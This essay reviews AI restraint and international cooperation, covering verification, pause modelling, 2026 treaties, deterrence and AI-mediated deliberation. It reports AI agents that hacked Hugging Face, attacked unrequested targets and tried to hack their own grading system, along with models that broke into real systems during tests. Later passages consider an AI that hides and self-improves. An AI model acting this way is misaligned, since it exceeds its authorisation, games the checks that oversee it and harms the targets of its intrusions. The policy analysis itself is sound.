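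Inspectors might have to look inside the data centre to tell these uses apart, and there they could also find trade secrets, military work and the model itself, which a spy could copy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure China that American companies had stopped could therefore give China what it needed to catch up. Coe and Vaynman's two requirements may be harder to meet together for AI than for missiles.

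Missile inspectors could also rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but they can't yet provide proof that all experts would accept, let alone a suspicious government.

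Counting the calculations used to train a model is easier than judging the resulting model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips, some of which are ready now. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer has used and for how long, and software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to hide their work.

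The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include chips that count their own calculations and stop at a limit, and mathematical proofs that a developer trained a model as claimed. Ansari cites an estimate that the counting chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so if chip companies started now, the chips would be common between 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so it would be harder to get every manufacturer to include the counters.

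Ansari makes the task look easier by accepting chips that could be tampered with, as long as inspectors would notice. Nuclear inspectors work in much the same way. But a limit on calculations would become less useful over time, because better algorithms let developers get more from each calculation.

### How long could a pause last?

Even a well-inspected pause might not hold for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research and keep installing more computing power. If the follower secretly resumed work, the leader would have to find out and restart before the follower caught up.

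A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. This is twice its six-month lag because the follower makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and it has less to absorb as it gets closer. Computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that waited before cheating would catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. After two years, the leader would have about half as much time to respond, even though its visible lead would be the same.

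Gan then asks whether either country would cheat. In the main example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1 if it is, while a country that keeps waiting as the other advances gets 0.6. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is *q*, cheating is worth *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average, which is no better than 2.5 once *q* reaches 32%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they usually fail to catch it in time.

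Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance that they catch a cheat within *w* months is

*q* = 1 − *e*^(−*mw*),

which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. Inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. The rate *m* therefore cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that, inspections good enough to deter it would cost more than the pause is worth.

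The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Month until which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
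| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot start |

A long pause would therefore need cheap inspections and slow growth in computing power. *Plan A*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, the length of a pause is limited only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also stopped both countries from installing new chips would remove the limit. Such a treaty would also deprive customers of a great deal of useful computing.

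Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the result depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind several of the model's numbers, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would become believable only after safety research had made a race less dangerous, so a pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

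Gan's model also counts being overtaken temporarily as a serious defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader. But the leader would restart when the planned three-year pause ended, and would still be first to build an AI that surpassed human scientists in every field. If only being first to build that AI mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating. On the other hand, Gan counts only the resources that inspections use up, and leaves out the risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Including that risk would make a pause harder to sustain.

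### How would an agreement end?

Most people who propose limits on AI want them to end once it is safe to continue. Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to set such an end point. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

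An AI agreement with a fixed end date would be easy to check, but companies could spend the last months preparing to speed up development as soon as it ended. An agreement that ended when experts judged AI safe would fit its purpose better, but governments might not trust the experts or accept being bound by them. Finke suggests combining the two approaches by setting limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing them.

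Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement starting to build a data centre large enough to rival the members. The fastest such site so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when work began would be free to respond by the time the site was finished.

The right to leave a treaty makes governments more willing to sign, but it also allows restraint to end when relations get worse. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one banning medium-range nuclear missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

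### What happened in 2026

For most of the AI boom, governments discussed hypothetical dangers. That changed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its own Claude models broke into real systems during security tests.

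Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He was also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. In September he proposed a plan in three steps for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have, as some bank supervisors have in banks.
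2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

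The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that would hold its rivals in place, which doesn't make the plan wrong but is a reason for someone else to set the limits.

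Governments acted a week later, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked for mandatory testing before release, the sharing of reports on serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. The official list had 22 signatures on 21 September, including two from Finland and one from the European Commission, so the leaders and ministers who signed represented 20 countries. Press reports counted 21 or 22 countries, perhaps because the call remained open to others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

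The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). At the same meeting, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Campaigners wanted more. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI companies and halt work on AI that improves itself. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) called for a ban on superintelligence.

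Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. After he and President Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to discuss AI's risks and benefits in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

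On 29 September, Trump and six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios reporter Zachary Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*), but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

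Nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text in Paris on 9 November. The governments included Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the September call. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, the United States and China did not, nor did any Chinese company. Many of the promises are loosely worded. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and governments will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

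The United States talked to China about safety while making it harder for Chinese companies to compete. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Before the rule, Chinese developers could use chips abroad that they could not import.

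Chip controls impose restraint on a rival without its agreement. In Gan's model they still help, because slowing the follower gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. If the follower's own research slows by a quarter, its initial catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.5. But the model leaves out China's likely resentment and its incentive to make its own chips, which American rules could not control.

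Trump and Xi met again in November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. They agreed that military decisions involving AI should also involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This seems broader than the agreement Xi and President Biden reached two years earlier, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involve" could mean little, since it could describe an officer who approves a machine's targets every few seconds.

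Britain wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to negotiate the compact in 2027, when it will lead the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 includes the United States and China, whose governments matter most for restraint, but getting both to sign may require weakening the compact.

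In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and evaluators of this kind at other companies too. Amodei also wanted a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 2 December, says that OpenAI also wants to pace development. But neither company has agreed to slow down by any measurable amount.

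### How much restraint does this amount to?

Four questions help distinguish real restraint from good intentions: whether a measure is binding, whether anyone verifies it, whether those who accept it give anything up, and whether it includes the leading developers or their governments. The table includes the European Union's AI Act, which predates the incidents but gave the European Commission new powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

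| Measure | Binding? | Verified? | Costly? | Who takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | No | No | No | 20 countries and the European Commission, but not the United States or China |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | Very little | Both governments |
| White House Accord | No | By audits | Somewhat | Six large AI companies |
| Paris Declaration | No | Partly | Somewhat | OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, the United States or China |
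| Shenzhen understanding | No | No | Not so far | Both governments |
| Anthropic's evaluators | No | Yes | Somewhat | One company |
| US chip rule | Yes | Through licences | Yes, mainly for Chinese developers | Imposed by the United States |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission can evaluate models | Yes, for developers | Any company that offers these models in the EU |

No agreement between rivals meets more than two or three of these conditions, and none limits how capable an AI system may be. The measures with legal force are not agreements between rivals. The chip rule slows China and leaves American developers free to race. The AI Act applies to American companies because they want European customers, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over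 their agents' hacking. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and that exemption might cover the tests in which the hacking happened.

This is a poor result after a warning as clear as the attack on Hugging Face, but weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. The first ozone treaty, signed in Vienna in 1985, did not limit any chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The Cold War hotline dates from 1963, the year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. But the first climate treaty, signed in 1992, also set no binding limits, and emissions are still rising more than thirty years later.

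The ozone negotiators moved quickly because restraint cost little and the largest producer of CFCs wanted an agreement. The United States has the strongest AI companies, but its president rejects international governance of AI, and slowing down would cost those companies a great deal. Even an agreement reached in two years might come too late, if Amodei was right in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

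## How much cooperation does a good outcome need, and of what kind?

The weak agreements of 2026 would matter less if a good outcome from AI needed little cooperation. The pessimistic argument assumes a good outcome needs a lot, both among the builders of advanced AI and between them and everyone else. How many people must cooperate depends partly on how their efforts combine.

### Walls and weak points

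The economist Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defenses to illustrate three ways individual efforts can determine a shared outcome. If the citizens build one wall and its strength depends on their total work, safety is a *sum-of-efforts* good. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, safety is a *weakest-link* good, because one lazy citizen can leave the whole city exposed. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety is a *best-shot* good, because one success is enough.

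Barrett applied these types to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book, a system for deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot good, since one country could protect everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to stop it. Slowing climate change depends mostly on total effort, so it can succeed even if a country as small as Monaco doesn't take part.

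Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, found that free riding is a smaller problem for weakest-link goods, which need everyone's cooperation, than for ordinary public goods. It is a larger problem for best-shot goods, which need only one person's effort. When each citizen builds part of a shared wall, one who stops at six feet while the others build to ten saves some work but is protected only to six feet. If one high wall is enough, each citizen can hope that somebody else will build it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. Hirshleifer thought the weaker incentive to free ride might explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when a community may survive only if each person does his duty.

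This is only partly encouraging about restraint. In Varian's model, the citizen with the least reason to build the wall determines its height, and a developer who thinks AI is harmless has very little reason to be careful. A developer also has more to gain from carelessness than a citizen does, because it may win the race rather than just save time.

### What happens as developers multiply?

Suppose each developer of advanced AI is careful with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If safety requires every developer to be careful, the chance of safety with *n* developers is 0.95ⁿ. If it requires only one careful developer, the chance is 1 − 0.05ⁿ. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which at least four in five developers must be careful.

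| Developers | One failure ruins everything | Four in five must be careful | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |

For 20 developers to have a 95% chance of safety in the weakest-link case, each would need a 99.7% chance of being careful. The same figure applies to each system if five developers build four dangerous systems each, because that also creates 20 chances of failure. Rules that keep developers careful may not last long enough to cover all of those systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US executive order that required companies to share safety details of powerful models with the government, but ended when the presidency changed hands.

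The table's figures depend on developers making mistakes independently, but developers may well copy one another's methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and ethics, cites a warning that AI agents built from the same components could share the same weaknesses. If all developers succeeded or failed together, every figure in the table would be 95%. Sharing methods would therefore make the weakest-link case much safer, but would remove the protection of several independent attempts.

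Good intentions would not solve the problem either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful mistake becomes more likely as the number of well-meaning people who can act alone grows. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will release it.

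If any one of five developers can launch an AI system, the least careful one decides. A different decision rule can give the most careful person that power instead. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests letting each member of a diverse governing committee start a shutdown of an AI system, so that one careful member is enough to stop it. But a single member could also stop a safe and useful system, so companies and governments may refuse such a rule.

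### Which kind of good is AI safety?

AI safety combines at least two of these types. Learning how to align advanced AI is close to a best-shot problem, because one team that found a reliable method could publish it for everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international project to do this research on a large scale, since each country might otherwise leave the expense to others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the possibility that one rich country might gain enough from the research to pay for it alone. But it also points out that safety work can make AI more capable, so whoever found the method might keep it secret to stay ahead.

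Getting every developer to use the method is a weakest-link problem. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines that one person builds a harmless AI, then a sloppy imitator builds one that kills everyone. The world needs a minimum standard that everyone meets, and extra care by the best developers adds little. Varian finds that in such cases courts should penalise people who fall below a set standard of care. Making one party pay for any damage would not work, because another party who expected full compensation would have no reason to be careful.

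The problem becomes easier if safe AI systems can stop unsafe ones. With 20 developers, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the weakest-link case was 36%. It would rise to 60% if the careful developers' systems stopped half of the unsafe ones, and to 90% if they stopped nine in ten. A good enough defence would therefore bring the problem much closer to a best-shot one, in which a few careful developers could protect everyone.

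Whether such a defence is possible depends partly on what it costs. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its gain, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the attacker keeps pushing and the defender has to do everything possible. Which side has the advantage may vary by field. A software company can send one repair to millions of computers, but an engineered virus could spread by itself while doctors were still trying to vaccinate billions of people.

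The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* doubts that defence would hold once many people had aligned AI systems that could improve themselves. One owner could tell such a system to hide, build its own factories, perhaps underground, and keep working until it found an attack that nobody could stop. This would be hardest to prevent if defenders waited for an attack before responding. They might catch the system earlier by monitoring the chips and electricity it needed, but that would require many countries to cooperate.

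### Who would have to cooperate?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that researchers who write about AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety, but disagree about whether cooperation can be made credible. The most optimistic view is that very little cooperation is needed, because a leading project that solved alignment could manage the remaining risks itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable American lead would provide time to make superintelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has described how an aligned system might carry out a "pivotal act", a single step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying the world's AI chips.

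MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives one strong reason not to rely on one project getting ahead of the rest. It predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, so a lead would be useless unless it lasted long enough for researchers to find much better methods. Even then, a project that could stop everyone else from building AI could probably make everyone else obey it too. A good outcome would then depend on a few people choosing to share power that nobody could take from them.

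In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubt that wise AI advisers would lead a dictator to the right values, though they often heard this view from early readers. Politicians usually choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. A dictator could use AI in the same way and never ask whether the outlook was wrong.

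A second group thinks a few states would be enough. Roussel and colleagues, for example, argue that a moratorium could be in each leading state's own interest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could restrain one another even without a treaty. They expect that if a state saw a rival getting close to total dominance, it would sabotage the rival's project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, neither state would try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and would combine it with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

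Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists objections from MIRI and other research organisations. States may not be able to see how far a rival has got or agree on what would justify an attack, and sabotage could start a war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would remain passive while a rival gained a permanent advantage, so states should try to make the resulting threats more stable. This is a good reason to set clear limits and keep communication channels open, but a weaker reason to expect deterrence to work, because a state that wrongly thinks its project is hidden will not be deterred.

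Even successful deterrence would protect only the states able to threaten one another. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* raises the possibility that great powers will cooperate on AI by letting each other treat weaker countries as they please. A small group of cooperating states may also lose control as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why the number of states that must cooperate might keep growing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that would almost certainly destroy the civilisation that invented it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made them from sand and a microwave oven. The remedy might be global institutions strong enough to restrain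 states, together with very effective policing of individuals. Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he recognises that these powers could lead to tyranny.

The main objection to a world government is that if it went wrong, people would have nowhere to escape. Governments are also far from wanting one. According to Chatham House, opponents of a moratorium point to the advantage that superintelligence would give the winner of a race. Predictions that the world needs a single government have also failed before. Garfinkel, in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, quotes Bertrand Russell's 1951 warning that the century would end in extinction, barbarism or world government unless something unforeseeable happened. None of the three came about, but nuclear weapons remained very hard to make, so Russell's mistake is only weak evidence about a technology that might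 become easy to copy.

All these views could miss a danger that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, which resembles gradual disempowerment, automated companies each produce what their customers order, but together they form an economy that nobody can redirect and that eventually uses up resources people need to survive. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* likewise argues that making each AI system reliable is not enough. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that this subject is neglected, with only six papers in its sample connecting AI safety and AI ethics work on it.

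Critics can reply that a system which let its owner starve was never really aligned, or repeat Davidson's point about truthful AI advisers. But a warning from such an adviser may not be enough. The two shopkeepers in a prisoner's dilemma both know that their advertising is wasteful, yet a truthful adviser would still tell each of them to keep advertising. The shopkeepers need an agreement with each other, and the owners of automated companies might need one too.

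Survival therefore doesn't always require broad cooperation. If defence takes few resources and only a few companies can build dangerous systems, a few careful parties might be enough. If attack takes few resources and many people can build such systems, nearly everyone has to cooperate. But a leading project, or two superpowers that deter each other, could prevent extinction without including everyone else or sharing the benefits with them.

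### Does humanity need a common goal?

Cooperation might not be enough for a good outcome if humanity has no consistent set of objectives. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues that it has none, citing wars, trade disputes and a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow.

A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose three countries have to rank economic growth, equality and the protection of nature.

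| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Growth | Equality | Nature |
| B | Equality | Nature | Growth |
| C | Nature | Growth | Equality |

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer growth to equality, two prefer equality to nature, and two prefer nature to growth. Each option then loses to another by majority vote, so majority voting can't produce a consistent ranking. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, every method of combining people's rankings into one consistent collective ranking must fail for some combinations of rankings, ignore unanimous preferences, let irrelevant options affect the result, or make one person a dictator.

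But people can agree on a great deal without agreeing on a complete ranking. If extinction were a fourth option, all three countries would put it last, and so would any reasonable method of combining their rankings. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* accepts that people share the aim of human survival, but calls it a "negative constraint" that cannot settle other disputes. A negative constraint may be enough for restraint, because countries that disagree about what a good society looks like can still agree not to build something that would kill them all.

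The paper's warning about speed is harder to answer. It argues that people have lived with inconsistent aims partly because their decisions took effect slowly enough for them to adjust. It compares advanced AI with the automated trading that helped cause a sudden stock market crash in 2010, when algorithms reacted to each other within thousandths of a second. Its remedies include compulsory delays before AI systems make irreversible decisions. Those delays would need agreement too, because a company or army that skipped them could act first.

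MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to keep disagreeing. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. If people had much more power, those who value pleasure above all might choose very different lives from those who value getting what they want. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people with different values could often do well by bargaining. For example, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

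The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose one group wants a good life for people in our own galaxy, while another wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took the other galaxies within reach, each could get almost everything it wanted. Even a small minority that cared about digital minds might be able to get everyone else to treat those minds well by offering something in return, if good treatment took few resources.

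These bargains fail when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If each wants every galaxy for temples to its own god, they can only divide them, and neither gains from trade. They can also fail for reasons that have more to do with power than with values:

- One side may make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.
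- A small group may hold all the power, leaving many values without anyone to bargain for them.
- A majority may ban something that matters greatly to a minority, even if the minority would have paid a high price to keep it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are therefore only moderately hopeful. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average be less than 1% as good as it could be, and the possibility of such bargains helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that people need a common goal. It also shows that much depends on who has something to bargain with, and humanity's record is relevant to that question.

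### Does the record apply to AI?

Migration, rights and the sharing of wealth are reasonable comparisons for some of what AI requires and poor ones for the rest.

| Task | Who has to act | Who suffers if they refuse | Closest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Leading developers and their governments | Everyone, including those who refused | Nuclear weapons, ozone, climate |
| Inclusion | Governments and their voters | Mostly people without a vote | Migration, rights |
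| Sharing | People and countries that profit from AI | Mostly people with little to offer in return | Aid, vaccines |

The best reason to reject the comparison when it comes to restraining AI is that powerful people would be protecting themselves. A government that turns away refugees does its own voters little obvious harm, but one that allows an AI catastrophe could get all of them killed. Restraint may also require only a few parties to agree. Past efforts to restrain dangerous technologies are therefore a better guide, and they include successes as well as failures.

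Anomaly's review of *Why Cooperate?* helps explain why human rights are different. Barrett had suggested that protecting them is a global public good, because people everywhere suffer when they learn of abuses. Anomaly objects that if the harm came from knowing about abuses, governments could provide the same good more easily by covering up massacres. The real reason to protect people's rights is that it benefits them, and this doesn't create the outside pressure that Hathaway found lacking.

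A pessimist can still defend the comparison. The governments that would have to restrain AI are largely the ones that cut aid and gave their own people vaccines first, and they answer to the same voters. European governments broke a legal commitment to relocate refugees, so signing an AI treaty would not guarantee compliance. Self-interest also encourages restraint only if leaders believe in the danger. A leader who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, or expects to escape it, may treat the risk to everyone else much as past leaders treated distant poverty.

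For inclusion and sharing, the comparison is much stronger, because a good outcome with AI would require nearly the same sacrifices from nearly the same people. Greater wealth might make them more generous, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find little sign of this among today's billionaires, who they estimate own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. If that wealth earned 5% a year after inflation, their giving would be only about 6% of the income. The main reason for optimism is that tiny shares of wealth could now be enough, though accepting millions of migrants requires a larger change in people's lives.

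The three tasks also affect one another. As long as only a few companies can build dangerous AI, they can agree on restraint without offering most countries anything. If many countries could build or host it, any one of them could undermine that restraint, so the powerful would need their help. Barrett similarly argues that every country has an interest in the stability of others because one failed state can prevent a disease from being eradicated. Poor countries whose help was needed might be able to demand a share of the gains in return for keeping the rules. But the powerful could also respond with threats or sabotage, and might lose less that way than by sharing.

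## Could AI make people better at cooperating?

Some optimists accept the pessimists' account of human nature and conclude that the world needs advanced AI sooner. People have had nuclear weapons since 1945, and no institution can reliably prevent their use. Even if the chance of nuclear war is only 0.5% a year, it compounds to 14% over thirty years and 39% over a century. On this view, an AI wiser than any government, with no country to favour, could find settlements that rivals would accept.

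This is a reason to hurry only if waiting would not make AI much safer. Suppose advanced AI would end the danger of nuclear war, but building it now would carry a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose also that waiting ten years would carry about a 5% chance of nuclear war. Waiting is still the better choice if research during those years would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to below about 16%. This comparison still favours haste too much because it treats the two disasters as equally bad, though a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and an AI catastrophe might not.

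*Why We Can't Align AI Until We Align Ourselves* makes a more basic objection. It builds on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that the main danger lies in the races and incentives that push people to deploy unsafe systems, more than in technical failure. Any AI meant to help people overcome their rivalries would have to be developed under those same pressures. This is a strong objection to relying on superintelligence, but it has less force against weaker systems, which already exist and might help people cooperate before the most dangerous ones arrive.

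### Finding common ground

The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought people could reach agreement through free and rational discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on more than 5,000 people in Britain. In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose the leading drafts. The members then voted on those drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

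In 75 of the groups, a sixth person also wrote a statement and would receive a generous bonus if the group liked it best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that AI can beat a professional.

Members' own opinions also moved closer together. In one set of experiments, the share of discussions in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. The procedure may explain more of this convergence than the AI does, since people seemed to converge just as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement. The AI's revised statements also included minority views, giving them a weight of about 36%, while minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average.

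Tessler and colleagues then recruited 200 people representative of the British population for three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The shift on asylum is striking given Europe's record on refugees, but participants did not have to accept or pay for any refugees themselves.

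*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method applied to a much deeper conflict. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the team worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants wrote statements and voted on them, and software scored each statement partly by its support in whichever group liked it least. By that measure, a statement with 75% support on one side and 70% on the other would rank above one with 95% and 40%. A language model condensed the highest-scoring statements, and participants voted again. They ended with joint demands to world leaders that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. But peacebuilders are the people on each side most willing to agree, and Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research.

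Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that searching for the most widely acceptable statement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by arguing with one another. An AI system can also misrepresent people without their noticing. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people less influence over the result.

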